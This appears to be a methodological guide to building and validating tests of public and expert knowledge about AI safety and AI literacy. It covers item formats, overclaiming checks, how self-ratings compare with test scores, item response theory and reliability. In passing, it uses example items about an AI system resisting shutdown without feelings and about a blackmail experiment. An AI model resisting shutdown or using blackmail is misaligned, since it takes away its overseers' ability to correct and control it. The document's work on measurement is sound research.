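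Trying out items on chatbots can save time, but a distractor that no chatbot picks may still attract many people. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, gave three AI models a 21-item physics test that was not yet public. When the models made mistakes, they consistently chose the same distractor, while students' mistakes were more spread out.

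### What each format can detect

Multiple choice is only one way to look for misunderstandings.

| Format | What it can detect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | Whether a person accepts a statement | Half of all random guesses are right, and the reason stays hidden |
| Multiple choice | Which of several known misunderstandings a person prefers | It misses right answers for wrong reasons and ideas that nobody listed |
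| Two-tier item (an answer, then a reason) | Right answers for wrong reasons | It takes longer to read, and the reasons can give away the answer |
| Confidence rating | Whether a wrong answer is a firm belief or a guess | Some people call themselves sure of everything |
| Short explanation | Ideas that the test writer did not expect | It is slow to mark and favors fluent writers |
| Scenario task | Whether a person notices a problem in a realistic setting | Several answers may be defensible, and each task takes time |

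True/false items are quick, and the Allen Institute for AI used them in a public quiz in 2021, but they can't distinguish people who understand why an answer is right from people who reach it through a misunderstanding. For example, people who understand the invoice argument will mark "An AI system can resist shutdown without having feelings" as true, and so will people who think that a programmer must have written a rule against shutdown.

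A two-tier item can often reveal a misunderstanding. The first question might be whether a chatbot with no internet access can give a false answer that sounds certain, and the second would be why. Someone who thinks the chatbot looks up its answers in a database can correctly answer "yes" to the first question and then choose "Some entries are out of date" as the reason, so only people who get both parts right should receive the point. With two answers and four reasons, someone guessing at random succeeds one time in eight. The writer has to make sure every reason fits with "yes", or a careful reader will work backward from the reasons.

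Confidence ratings would have made the Searchlight result more useful. Someone who is sure of the database answer needs a correction, while someone who guessed it may only need the information. The simplest version adds "How sure are you?" after each item, with three or four levels. Adding these ratings to the score could give two people with the same knowledge different scores, so it is safer to report them separately.

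Asking people for short written explanations works best early on, when the test maker is still collecting wrong ideas. Markers should be careful when interpreting human-sounding words in the answers. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews in the United States and India, found that people lack clear vocabulary for how chatbots work and fall back on words such as "thinking" and "reading". Someone who writes that the agent "wants to finish the invoices" may believe it has feelings or may just lack a better verb. Two people should mark a sample of the answers independently and compare their decisions before marking the rest.

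Scenario tasks come closest to real use. Li and colleagues based many of theirs on reported incidents, and made the chatbot fictional so that opinions about a familiar product would not affect the answers. In one scenario, the chatbot drafts a legal letter about a parking ticket and cites court cases that do not exist. The researchers wrote it to illustrate a lack of transparency about what the chatbot can do, but after expert review they also accepted hallucination (inventing facts) as a correct answer. If the answer key had listed only the first failure, people who gave the more obvious answer would have lost marks.

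For a 20-item public test, a sensible mixture would be mostly multiple-choice items, with a few two-tier items on the concepts where interviewees most often gave right answers for wrong reasons. A test for people who supervise AI agents could devote more time to scenarios.

### "Don't know", clues and hard words

Whether to offer a "don't know" option depends on how the results will be used. In a survey of what the public believes, the option helps separate people who have no idea from people who hold a misunderstanding. The published shares for the Searchlight question about responses add up to 100%, so people who had no idea either guessed or do not appear in the figures.

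A "don't know" option can be unfair when each person receives a score. Suppose two people both know the answers to 12 of 20 four-option items and have no idea about the other eight. The one who guesses can expect two extra points, while the one who chooses "don't know" gets none. The score then partly measures willingness to guess. It is better to leave the option out and tell everyone to answer every item. Some scoring models can then estimate how often people with little knowledge get an item right.

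Clues in the wording let people find the answer without knowing the subject. One is the repeated word in the invoice question. Another is cautious wording, which is typical of AI safety specialists. If the correct option says that a model "may sometimes" do something and the wrong options contain "always" and "never", a practiced test taker will choose the cautious one. The writer can avoid this by putting "may" in every option or in none. To check for clues, the writer can show people the four options without the question. If far more than a quarter of them pick the right one, the options contain a clue.

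Difficult language causes the opposite problem, because people who understand the concept get the item wrong. When Hestenes interviewed 16 physics graduate students about the force test, ten had moderate to severe difficulty understanding English text, including five of the eight Americans. They mostly stumbled over small words such as prepositions. The researchers dropped two questions that students misread more often than not. AI safety items often contain wording that is similarly easy to misread, such as "unless", "despite" and double negatives like "not unsafe".

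Writers may also worry about verbs that make AI sound human, such as "decides". Hou and colleagues tested passages with and without such language on 718 participants. For 12 of the 13 opinions they measured, the evidence favored no meaningful difference. This is somewhat reassuring for question writers, although the study measured opinions, not answers to test items. Human-sounding verbs in a distractor still need care, since the verb may be the only thing that makes the option wrong.

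Technical terms distort results more. In the Searchlight poll, 51% knew what it means for an AI system to hallucinate, while 21% thought it means that the system creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions have overwhelmed it. A person can know that chatbots invent facts without having met this use of the word, so the result doesn't support the conclusion in *How do people think AI works?* that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. To separate knowledge of the term from knowledge of the behavior, a test maker could give half of a trial group the technical term and the other half a plain description, "gives a false answer that sounds certain". If the second group does much better, the original question mainly tests vocabulary.

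## Why self-rated familiarity cannot stand in for tested knowledge

Many surveys only ask people how well they know a subject, which takes one line, whereas a good test question takes interviews, expert review and a trial. The evidence so far suggests that self-ratings can't replace a test, because they don't rank people in roughly the same order. A survey of AI experts illustrates several of the problems.

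### What 111 experts said they knew

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% (111 people) took part. They rated their familiarity with eight terms by choosing "Never heard of it", "Heard of it", "Know a little", "Know a fair amount" or "Know it well". Four terms came from machine learning, ranging from "machine learning algorithms", which everyone knew at least a little, to "Markov random fields", which 41% had at most heard of. The other four came from AI safety. The least familiar of these was coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI systems should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

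| Safety term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little (the remainder) | Know a fair amount or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results section 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 16% knew it a little, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true figure is probably higher, because the remaining 63% includes both people who had never heard the term and people who had heard it but knew nothing more. A journalist who read only the abstract would wrongly conclude that four in five experts had never heard of it. Publishing the share for each of the five answers would prevent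 this kind of mistake.

Field also found that 15% of people who said they knew scalable oversight fairly well or well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

That is a lot to conclude from so few people. If all 111 answered, about 26 knew scalable oversight well, and the 15% of them who agreed with the off-switch statement were four people. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship program, ERA:AI in Cambridge, during which Field ran the survey. Apparently only seven of them rated the statements, because all nine of their average ratings match a whole number divided by seven, after rounding. They averaged 1.29 on the off-switch statement, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly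 agree). Seven ratings with that average add up to nine, so none of the seven can have agreed. If all seven were among the 26, then four of the remaining 19 agreed, or 21%. In groups this small, the difference between 21% and 41% could well be due to chance.

Even a solid difference would not establish the direction of causation, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. In a small experiment within Field's survey, participants read a randomly assigned passage, such as a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk, and then rated the statements again. Their opinions changed little, and the data were too weak to establish any effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak intervention, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that ignorance explains the skepticism.

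The most important gap for a test maker is that Field had no way to check the ratings. Someone who chose "Know it well" for scalable oversight might have thought it meant hiring more content moderators. People are just as likely to underrate what they know. In the survey, 43% of the experts said they had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, the formal name for fitting a model so that its average error on the training data is as small as possible. Many machine-learning practitioners do this routinely, so most of the 43% probably knew the idea but not the name.

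### An earlier survey with firmer labels

A familiarity scale works better when its labels describe something a person has done. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or at ICML, another leading conference. Of the 3,030 people they contacted in autumn 2019, 524 answered at least part of the survey. On their slider for familiarity with AI safety research, 0 meant, for example, that respondents were hearing of the concept for the first time, and 4 meant that they had worked on the topic. In principle, anyone could check a 4 against a list of the respondent's publications, but there is no similar way to check an answer such as "know it well".

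In this survey, 40% chose 3 or 4 and only 3% chose 0. Field's respondents appeared much less familiar, but the two surveys asked about different things. The 2019 questionnaire first defined AI safety research broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Someone who had spent years making image-recognition software robust to unusual inputs could honestly choose 4 without having come across instrumental convergence.

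The researchers also asked how much priority AI safety research should receive compared with the present, from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more"), and 68% wanted more. They then estimated how priority varied with familiarity among 284 respondents:

predicted priority = 0.709 + 0.100 × familiarity

Someone at the bottom of the familiarity scale would score about 0.7 on priority, and someone at the top about 1.1. The coefficient of 0.100 has a standard error of 0.049, and it fell to 0.086 when the researchers controlled for gender, location and workplace. Neither figure was statistically significant after correcting for testing many relationships at once. Familiarity accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in priority, but it significantly predicted support for reviewing the possible harms of research before publication. Familiarity may therefore matter for some opinions and hardly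 at all for others. The survey took place three years before the release of ChatGPT and is now mainly useful as an example of how to ask the question.

### Mixing in terms that don't exist

Researchers can test familiarity ratings by including invented terms. Psychologists call claiming to know such terms "overclaiming". In *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*, Paulhus and Harms (2004) gave students a list of 150 names and terms from ten fields, a fifth of them invented. The physical science entries included the invented "cholarine" and "plates of parallax" alongside the real "photon" and "plate tectonics". Students rated each entry from 0 ("Never heard of it") to 6 ("Know it well").

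The simplest scoring uses the hit rate H, which is the share of real terms a person claims to know, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of invented terms the person claims to know. Accuracy is H − F, and the general tendency to say yes is H + F. Suppose three people see 20 real AI safety terms and five invented ones.

*Illustration only: invented respondents*

| Person | Real terms claimed | Invented terms claimed | H | F | Accuracy (H − F) | Tendency to say yes (H + F) |
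|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 16 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| Ben | 10 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chloe | 16 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An ordinary familiarity survey would give Anna and Chloe the same score and put Ben last. If the survey includes invented terms, Ben ranks well ahead of Anna. Her claims to know the real terms are hard to believe because she also says she recognizes three invented ones. She may not be lying, since an invented term may remind her of a real one.

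Many researchers prefer a measure from signal detection theory, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Anna's d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. Ben and Chloe have no finite value, because z(0) is minus infinity, so a researcher who uses only a few invented terms must either apply a correction or use the plain difference. Individual scores are also imprecise when there are few invented terms. If Ben ticked one by mistake, his accuracy would drop from 0.50 to 0.30. Averages over several hundred people would be much steadier.

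In their first study, Paulhus and Harms found that accuracy correlated 0.46 with scores on a short IQ test. Among college students, self-ratings of intelligence rarely correlate above 0.25 with IQ scores. The tendency to claim familiarity was related to narcissism rather than IQ. The accuracy measure still worked when researchers warned people that the list contained invented terms. An earlier paper on the method, *The Over-Claiming Technique*, reports that the overclaiming measure also still worked when researchers told people to try to make a good impression. This evidence comes from tests of general knowledge, so a version for AI safety would need its own trial.

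Test writers need to check that their invented terms are not already in use. *Detailed Methods for Study 2*, a supplement to a psychology study, describes pairing the real term "Cloud Computing" with the invented "Randomized Digital Arrays" and then searching Google to confirm that the invented term did not exist. A test on AI safety might use "lateral goal annealing". Researchers in the field coin new terms so often that the writer should repeat the search before every use.

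*Vocabulary overclaiming* raises two objections to such checklists. First, how often people claim to know an invented term depends partly on how familiar it sounds, so a high false-alarm rate may result from the writer's choice of terms. Second, the checklists don't test claims about real terms. Chloe may have picked up all 16 names from a podcast and be unable to explain any of them. Invented terms can expose inflated ratings, but only a question about a term's meaning can show whether someone understands it.

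### When people agree with everything

Many AI literacy questionnaires ask people whether they agree with flattering statements about themselves, so someone who tends to agree with whatever they read will appear highly literate. A reverse-worded item, for which agreement indicates low literacy, can reveal this tendency. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) included one among eight items they gave to 121 adults in the United States and Britain. Respondents rated the statement that they are "never alert" to privacy and security issues when they use AI.

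After the researchers reversed this item's scores, it correlated only 0.19 with the total of the other seven. Fifteen people, or 12%, chose 6 or 7 out of 7, which meant claiming that they are never alert to privacy problems. Some may have meant it, but others probably overlooked "never", especially as the next statement was "I am always alert to the abuse of AI technology." A person who chose 6 for every item would look skilled on seven and careless on the eighth, where reverse scoring turns a 6 into a 2.

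Park and colleagues reasonably left the single confusing item out of their literacy score, but this removed the only check on automatic agreement. Answers to the remaining seven items could correlate partly because the same people choose high numbers throughout. One of these items is about how often a person uses generative AI, although regular users in the Searchlight poll understood chatbots no better than anyone else. A better questionnaire would contain several reversed items without words like "never" or "not", such as "I use AI products before finding out what they do with my data."

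### How closely self-ratings match test scores

The most direct evidence comes from studies that gave the same people a self-rating questionnaire and a scored test. Verí combined three such studies of German-speaking adults, in which the correlations between self-ratings and test scores were 0.21, 0.04 and 0.05. The pooled correlation was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.055 means that someone in the top half on self-ratings has about a 52% chance of being in the top half on the test. At the upper end of the interval, the chance is 55%.

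The pooled figure is weak evidence, partly because all three studies come from one research program and use the same family of questionnaires. The largest has 77% of the weight, and its published p-value of 0.11 doesn't fit its correlation and sample size, which would give about 0.02. A comparison within one of the three is more convincing. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduced a 51-item test, AICOS, whose scores correlated 0.58 with another knowledge test, according to Verí, but only 0.04 with self-ratings. Because AICOS scores matched the other test that well, random noise in them is unlikely to explain the low correlation with self-ratings.

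Self-ratings can correlate weakly with test scores even when the questionnaire and test are built on the same framework to reduce differences in content. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two such measures to 288 Taiwanese teachers. The correlations between the parts of the questionnaire and the parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Measurement error lowers correlations, which can be corrected by dividing them by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Even with the lowest reliabilities the researchers report for any part, 0.63 and 0.75, the strongest correlation would rise only to about 0.35.

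Some teachers overrated their knowledge and others underrated it. A statistical grouping identified 43 teachers with high self-ratings and weaker test scores, and 59 with low self-ratings and near-average scores. Choosing people for training by self-rating would miss many of the first group and send many of the second on courses they need less.

A correlation between self-ratings and test scores measures whether people who rate themselves higher also score higher, so it can't show whether they overestimate themselves. If everyone overrated their knowledge by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.39 between students' self-ratings and their scores on five questions, and suggests that the students may have overestimated their abilities. The estimate is also imprecise. The p-value of about 0.21 implies a sample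 of roughly a dozen, so the true correlation could easily be zero or somewhat positive.

Subtracting test scores from self-ratings to measure overconfidence can also mislead, because the difference correlates mechanically with the test score. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which examines overconfidence among Canadian adults, avoids difference scores for this reason. Even if self-ratings and test scores are unrelated and equally spread out, the difference between them will correlate −0.71 with the test score, because the test score is part of the difference. People with the lowest test scores will then seem the most overconfident, even if everyone answered at random. It is safer to show the two scores side by side, or to estimate how well one predicts the other.

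### What self-ratings are good for

Self-ratings are the right tool when researchers want to know what people believe about themselves. According to Verí, researchers can use them to find out what training people think they need, describe how confident people are and record whether people feel that a course has changed them. Researchers can also use confidence ratings alongside a test to identify people who are sure of wrong answers.

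Questions about habits may predict performance better than questions about ability. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire on critical thinking while using AI, developed in six studies with 1,341 participants. In a fact-checking task with an AI system, people who scored higher on the questionnaire judged more accurately whether claims were true. Perhaps people can report what they usually do more reliably than how good they are at it. Polls that single out self-described AI experts, such as one by the Future of Life Institute, rely on the weaker questions about ability, as do surveys in which lawmakers rate their own understanding.

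Familiarity ratings can also help a test writer choose words. Only about 23 of Field's 111 experts claimed to know the term "instrumental convergence" even fairly well, which is a good reason to describe the idea in plain language even when the test takers are machine-learning researchers. A repeat of that survey could keep the ratings, add a few invented terms and follow the rating for instrumental convergence with the invoice question. If people who said they "know it well" answered correctly no more often than the rest, the ratings would not be measuring understanding. The repeat would need a larger sample, because so few of Field's experts claimed to know the term.

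## How answers are turned into scores

The simplest score is the number of correct answers. Before reporting it, a test maker should try the items on a group of people, because the count alone doesn't show whether some items are faulty or how much a person's total depends on luck.

### Counting correct answers

Two numbers describe each item in a trial. The first is difficulty, the share of people who answer correctly, so a higher value means an easier item. The second is the item-total correlation, which measures whether people who get the item right also do well on the rest of the test.

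When Jin and colleagues tried out 25 questions on generative AI with 200 students, 90% identified a task that such AI does well, but only 27% chose the correct description of a large language model. Answers to the two questions correlated almost equally with overall performance on the test, at 0.36 and 0.38. A hard question can therefore separate strong from weak test takers about as well as an easy one.

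The total in this calculation should leave out the item itself. On a test of ten equally hard, uncorrelated items, each item would still correlate about 0.32 with a total that included it.

Cronbach's alpha estimates the reliability of the whole test from how closely the items go together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − S/V)

Here k is the number of items, V is the variance of the total scores (their standard deviation, or SD, squared), and S is the sum of the items' variances. If a share p of people get an item right, that item's variance is p(1 − p).

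Suppose 90% of people get each of ten items right and 70% get each of another ten right. Then S is 10 × 0.09 + 10 × 0.21 = 3. If people's answers to different items were unrelated, V would also be 3 and alpha would be zero. If the SD of the totals is 3, V is 9. V is larger than S because people who do well on one item tend to do well on others. Alpha is then 20/19 × (1 − 3/9) = 0.70.

Alpha depends heavily on test length. In *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)*, Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025) report an alpha of 0.74 for a 28-item test and 0.61 for a ten-item version. The Spearman-Brown formula, the standard adjustment for test length, predicts only 0.50 for ten typical items. The short version probably did better because the researchers favored items that discriminated well between stronger and weaker test-takers.

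A high alpha doesn't show that a test measures the right thing, since items that all measure reading skill would also go together well.

### How far to trust one person's score

The standard error of measurement converts reliability into points on the test:

standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

For a 20-item test with a standard deviation of 3 and a reliability of 0.70, the standard error of measurement is 3 × √0.30, or about 1.6 points. A 95% band extends about 3.2 points in each direction, so someone who scores 14 has a band of about 11 to 17. Because both scores contain error, two people's scores would have to differ by at least five points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Raising the reliability to 0.90 would require a test with a total of about 77 items of the same quality.

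Group averages are much more precise than individual scores. On the 51-item AICOS test, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* reports an average of 31.0 for people with an academic degree and 26.9 for people without one. The 95% band for one person's score is about six points in each direction, wider than the gap between the groups. But each group had at least 250 people, so the 95% interval for the gap is only about 2.8 to 5.3 points. The test can show that graduates know more on average, but it can't reliably rank two people who are four points apart.

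Testing more people doesn't make any one person's score more precise. In *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy*, Guan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a ten-item adaptation of Jin and colleagues' test in a survey of almost 2.4 million vocational students in China, but the reliability was only 0.63.

### Modeling the chance of a correct answer

A simple count gives every item the same weight, and the standard error above is the same for everyone. Item response theory (IRT) drops both assumptions by modeling each person's chance of answering each item correctly. The two-parameter model is

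P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the chance that the person answers the item correctly.
- θ (theta) is the person's ability. By convention, the average of the trial group is usually 0 and its SD is 1.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%.
- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises with ability around b.
- exp is the exponential function, so exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x.

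Suppose the invoice question has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, which would make it slightly hard for the trial group. For a person with θ = −0.5, the exponent is −1.5 × (−0.5 − 0.5) = 1.5. Since exp(1.5) is about 4.48, P is 1/5.48, or 18%.

A person who doesn't know the answer can still guess it. The three-parameter model therefore adds a floor, c, below which the chance can't fall:

chance with guessing = c + (1 − c) × P

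With four options, c is often set to 0.25. The chance for the person at −0.5 then rises from 18% to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.18, or 39%.

| Ability θ | Chance without guessing | Chance with a floor of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 18% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 86% |

Adding the floor changes the meaning of b, because the chance of a correct answer at θ = b is no longer 50%. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* uses the three-parameter model but still describes b as the 50% point, which is true only for items whose floor is zero.

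Once a computer has estimated the items' values from a trial, it can look for the ability that makes a person's answers most probable. For example, someone answers three items with a = 1.5, no guessing, and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and gets only the third wrong. The chance of this result is 33% for a person with θ = 0, 42% at 0.5 and 39% at 1. It peaks at about 0.6, which is the best estimate of the person's ability. If everyone answers the same items and all of them have the same a, people with the same number of correct answers get the same estimate. If a varies, a correct answer to a more discriminating item raises the estimate more.

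The guessing floor is the least secure part of the model. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) notes that researchers have questioned whether guessing is the same for everyone who answers an item. This assumption is especially doubtful for a concept inventory, because someone who firmly believes that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will choose the database option nearly every time, so their chance of being right is close to zero. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) left out the floor partly for this reason. A test maker can compare how well the model fits with and without a floor. Jin and colleagues found that adding one did not significantly improve the fit for their test, but the best-fitting model for AICOS included one.

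### Why one test cannot suit beginners and experts

An item reveals most about people who have a middling chance of getting it right. If someone is almost certain to answer correctly, a correct answer adds little to what the tester already knew. IRT expresses this as item information, which without guessing is

information = a²P(1 − P)

For the invoice question, information peaks at 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56 where ability equals difficulty (θ = b). It falls to 0.34 one unit away and 0.10 two units away. A guessing floor of 0.25 requires a longer formula, which lowers the value at θ = b to 0.34 because some correct answers are lucky guesses.

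The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the information summed across all the items. A total of 4 gives an error of 0.5, and a total of 16 halves it to 0.25.

The table compares two invented 20-item tests. Every item has a = 1.5 and no guessing. The easy items have a difficulty of −1.5 and the hard ones 1.5.

| Person | Ability θ | Expected score, easy test | Expected score, hard test |
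|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | −1.5 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Slightly better beginner | −1.0 | 13.6 | 0.5 |
| Expert | 1.5 | 19.8 | 10.0 |
| Slightly better expert | 2.0 | 19.9 | 13.6 |

On the easy test, the two beginners score 3.6 points apart, but the two experts score only 0.1 apart because both experts get nearly everything right. On the hard test, the experts score 3.6 points apart and both beginners score almost nothing. If the beginners could guess among four options, they would each average a little over five points, mostly by luck.

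Jin and colleagues' test is fairly easy for students, who got an average of 67% of the final items right in the first trial. It is most informative at θ = −0.8 and less informative for stronger students. That suits a test meant to find people who need more teaching, but a similar test would be a poor way to compare AI engineers. To cover a wider range, Hornberger and colleagues chose items with difficulties spread between about −2 and 2. However, when ten items are spread out, few of them are informative about any one person. If a test is only meant to show whether people are above or below a certain level, concentrating the items near that level is more efficient.

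### How many people a trial needs

Models with more parameters require more test-takers. The Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination, requires the fewest. *Sample Size and Item Calibration*, a guide to such models, suggests a rule of thumb of at least eight correct and eight incorrect answers for each item. In a trial of 100 people, an item that 95% get right would have only about five incorrect answers, too few to meet this rule.

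The usual recommended sample size is 500 people for the two-parameter model and 1,000 for the three-parameter model, according to *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026). *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* reports that some researchers accept 200 for the two-parameter model. Short tests need larger samples because they provide less evidence about each person's ability. *Item response theory modelling of the trait emotional intelligence questionnaire-short form* cites minimums of 500 to 750 people for 10 to 20 items and 250 people for 30 items.

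Published AI literacy tests have sometimes used fewer test-takers. Jin and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model to 20 items using answers from 355 students, and AICOS fitted a three-parameter model using answers from 514 adults. The item values from such trials are usable but should be reported with their margins of error.

The only way to find the right sample size for a particular test is to run a simulation. The tutorial *Sample-Size Planning in Item-Response Theory* explains how to generate artificial answers from assumed item values, fit the model to them and check how closely its estimates match those values. Without a simulation, a reasonable plan for a 20-item safety test would be to use a two-parameter model with at least 500 people, or simple counts or a Rasch model if only 100 or 200 are available.

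Who takes part in the trial also matters. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) used answers from 3,205 astronomy students, but neither the two-parameter nor the three-parameter model fitted the answers they gave before being taught the subject. Most people have never taken a course on AI safety, so their answers may also fit these models poorly, even in a very large trial.

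### One score or several

Using a single total score means assuming that the items mostly measure one thing. That is doubtful for AI safety, because someone who knows a lot about misuse may know little about governance or how alignment fails.

Factor analysis tests this by examining how items correlate. If all the answers depend on one general understanding of AI safety, misuse items should correlate with each other only as strongly as their links to that understanding imply. If they correlate more strongly, knowledge of misuse is probably partly separate. A test maker can fit a model with one factor and a model with three related factors (technical failures, misuse and governance), then compare how closely each reproduces the correlations.

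The comparison may not give a clear answer. AICOS has six areas, and a one-factor and a six-factor model both fitted its data very well. The RMSEA, a common measure of misfit, was 0.010 for the one-factor model and 0.009 for the six-factor model, and values below 0.05 are considered good. Scores for the six areas correlated between 0.27 and 0.54. Correcting for measurement error with the published reliabilities raises the weakest correlation to about 0.44 and the strongest to about 0.76. If the areas all measured the same knowledge, the corrected correlations would be close to 1. The six areas therefore seem to be related but distinct, even though one factor describes the answers almost as well as six.

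Even when areas are distinct, a short test may measure them too unreliably to justify separate scores. The 18-item version of AICOS has three items per area, and the area scores have reliabilities of 0.39 to 0.56. Its developers therefore also tried a single overall score, which had a reliability of 0.84.

In 2008, the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed that a subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts a person's true standing in that area better than the total score does. Suppose a 20-item safety test has a reliability of 0.70 and includes seven misuse items with a reliability of 0.45. The misuse subscore then accounts for 45% of the variation in true knowledge of misuse. If true knowledge of misuse correlates 0.9 with true knowledge overall, the total score accounts for 0.9² × 0.70, or 57%, so it is the better predictor of what a person knows about misuse. If the correlation were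 only 0.7, the total would account for 34% and the subscore would be worth reporting.

Items that share a scenario can look like a separate factor. If three questions are about the same blackmail experiment, someone who misreads the description may get all three wrong. The three items will then correlate because of the shared description rather than a separate area of knowledge, and alpha will be too high. Test makers check for pairs of items that still correlate after the model has accounted for ability, often with a limit of 0.2. The AICOS developers dropped one item because its remaining correlation with another reached 0.21.

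### What a faulty item looks like

The clearest warning that an item may be flawed is that strong test takers miss it. To check an item, a test maker can sort people by their scores on the other items, divide them into thirds and compare how many in each third got it right.

*Illustration only: invented results for five items*

| Item | Lowest third correct | Middle third correct | Highest third correct | Likely explanation |
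|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 55% | 81% | The item works well |
| 2 | 14% | 19% | 52% | A common misunderstanding makes it hard, but it works |
| 3 | 96% | 98% | 99% | It is too easy to separate anyone in this group |
| 4 | 30% | 21% | 6% | The answer key is wrong |
| 5 | 31% | 42% | 45% | Strong test takers see two defensible answers |

The test maker next looks at which options the highest third chose. For item 4, most of them would probably agree on one "wrong" option that is really correct, so the test maker can correct the key and rescore everybody. For item 5, they would split between two options, and the item needs new wording and another trial. IRT also exposes items like item 4, because their discrimination is negative, meaning the chance of a correct answer falls as ability rises. In the original pool of 107 AICOS items, one had a discrimination of −13.15. The developers later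 cut the pool to 51.

One question in Jin and colleagues' trial asked why model alignment is important. The options included making AI systems safer and closer to human values, and bringing the model's responses into line with users' requests. People use "alignment" in both senses, so a well-informed student could have chosen either. Only 30% gave the keyed answer, and the item's correlation was 0.25. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, guessing and irrelevant complexity among the common causes of low discrimination.

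The researchers dropped this question because its correlation of 0.25 was below their minimum of 0.30. With 200 students, however, the 95% interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.37, so the question may have been no worse than some they kept. Dropping it also left the test without a question on alignment, one of the 25 concepts in the blueprint. It would have been better to add a definition to the question and test it again. The AICOS developers gave more weight to content and kept six items with questionable statistics because no other items covered the same points.

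An item that very few people answer correctly should also be checked. In Guan and colleagues' adaptation, only 8% of students got one item right, and its discrimination was 0.157. Random guessing among four options would have produced about 25%, so most students must have been drawn to a wrong option. They may share a misunderstanding, or the translation or answer key may be wrong. The researchers kept the item. The statistics alone can't show which explanation is correct, but interviews with a few high scorers who missed the item probably could.

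Some faults don't appear in the data. Jin and colleagues kept a question on whether "we" should restrict the outputs of generative AI, although it asks for a value judgment. It had a correlation of 0.38, and 80% of students gave the keyed answer. It is a good item by the usual statistics because students who knew more about AI also tended to share the opinion in the answer key.

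## How existing AI literacy tests were validated

Researchers have tried several AI literacy tests on hundreds or thousands of people. The results show how much evidence researchers could realistically gather for a safety test, and how easily a good reliability figure can mislead.

Lintner's 2024 review assessed the evidence behind 16 AI literacy scales. According to jacehargis's blog summary, *Measuring AI Literacy*, the evidence on internal structure and consistency was good overall. Researchers had less often reported retest reliability (whether people get similar scores on two occasions), responsiveness (whether scores rise when people learn something) or measurement error. There was also little evidence that the scales work in more than one country. The extra work involved probably explains much of this pattern. Researchers can calculate alpha, a measure of internal consistency, from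 one sitting, but a retest requires the same people to come back, and a study of responsiveness also requires a course for them to take in between.

### The Hornberger test and its short form

Marie Hornberger's group wrote its test in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and validated it with 1,286 students in Germany. Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues later revised 12 items that new technology might have made outdated and translated the test into English (*A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students*, 2025). In December 2023 they gave the 30 items to 1,465 students in Germany, the UK and the US. The students averaged 15 correct answers, compared with about 7.5 expected from guessing. On the hardest item, about human influence in AI, 27% answered correctly, which is close to the rate expected from guessing.

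To compare countries fairly, the researchers looked for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. They found it in two items, one on how computers represent knowledge, which was easier for students in Germany, and one on ethical principles, which was easier for those in the UK and the US. They removed both and found no item that favored men or women. On the remaining 28 items, the German students scored 0.50 higher on the ability scale than the British students and 0.61 higher than the Americans. These gaps are large relative to the standard deviation of ability, which was 0.88, but the students were paid volunteers and do not represent their countries.

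The test became less reliable between the two studies. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* cites an alpha of 0.82 for the German version, and the international study reports 0.74. Shortening the test from 31 items to 28 would have lowered alpha only to about 0.80. Hornberger and colleagues attribute the fall to a more varied sample, but a more varied sample usually raises alpha because its members differ more in what they know. The translation and the revised wording are other possible causes.

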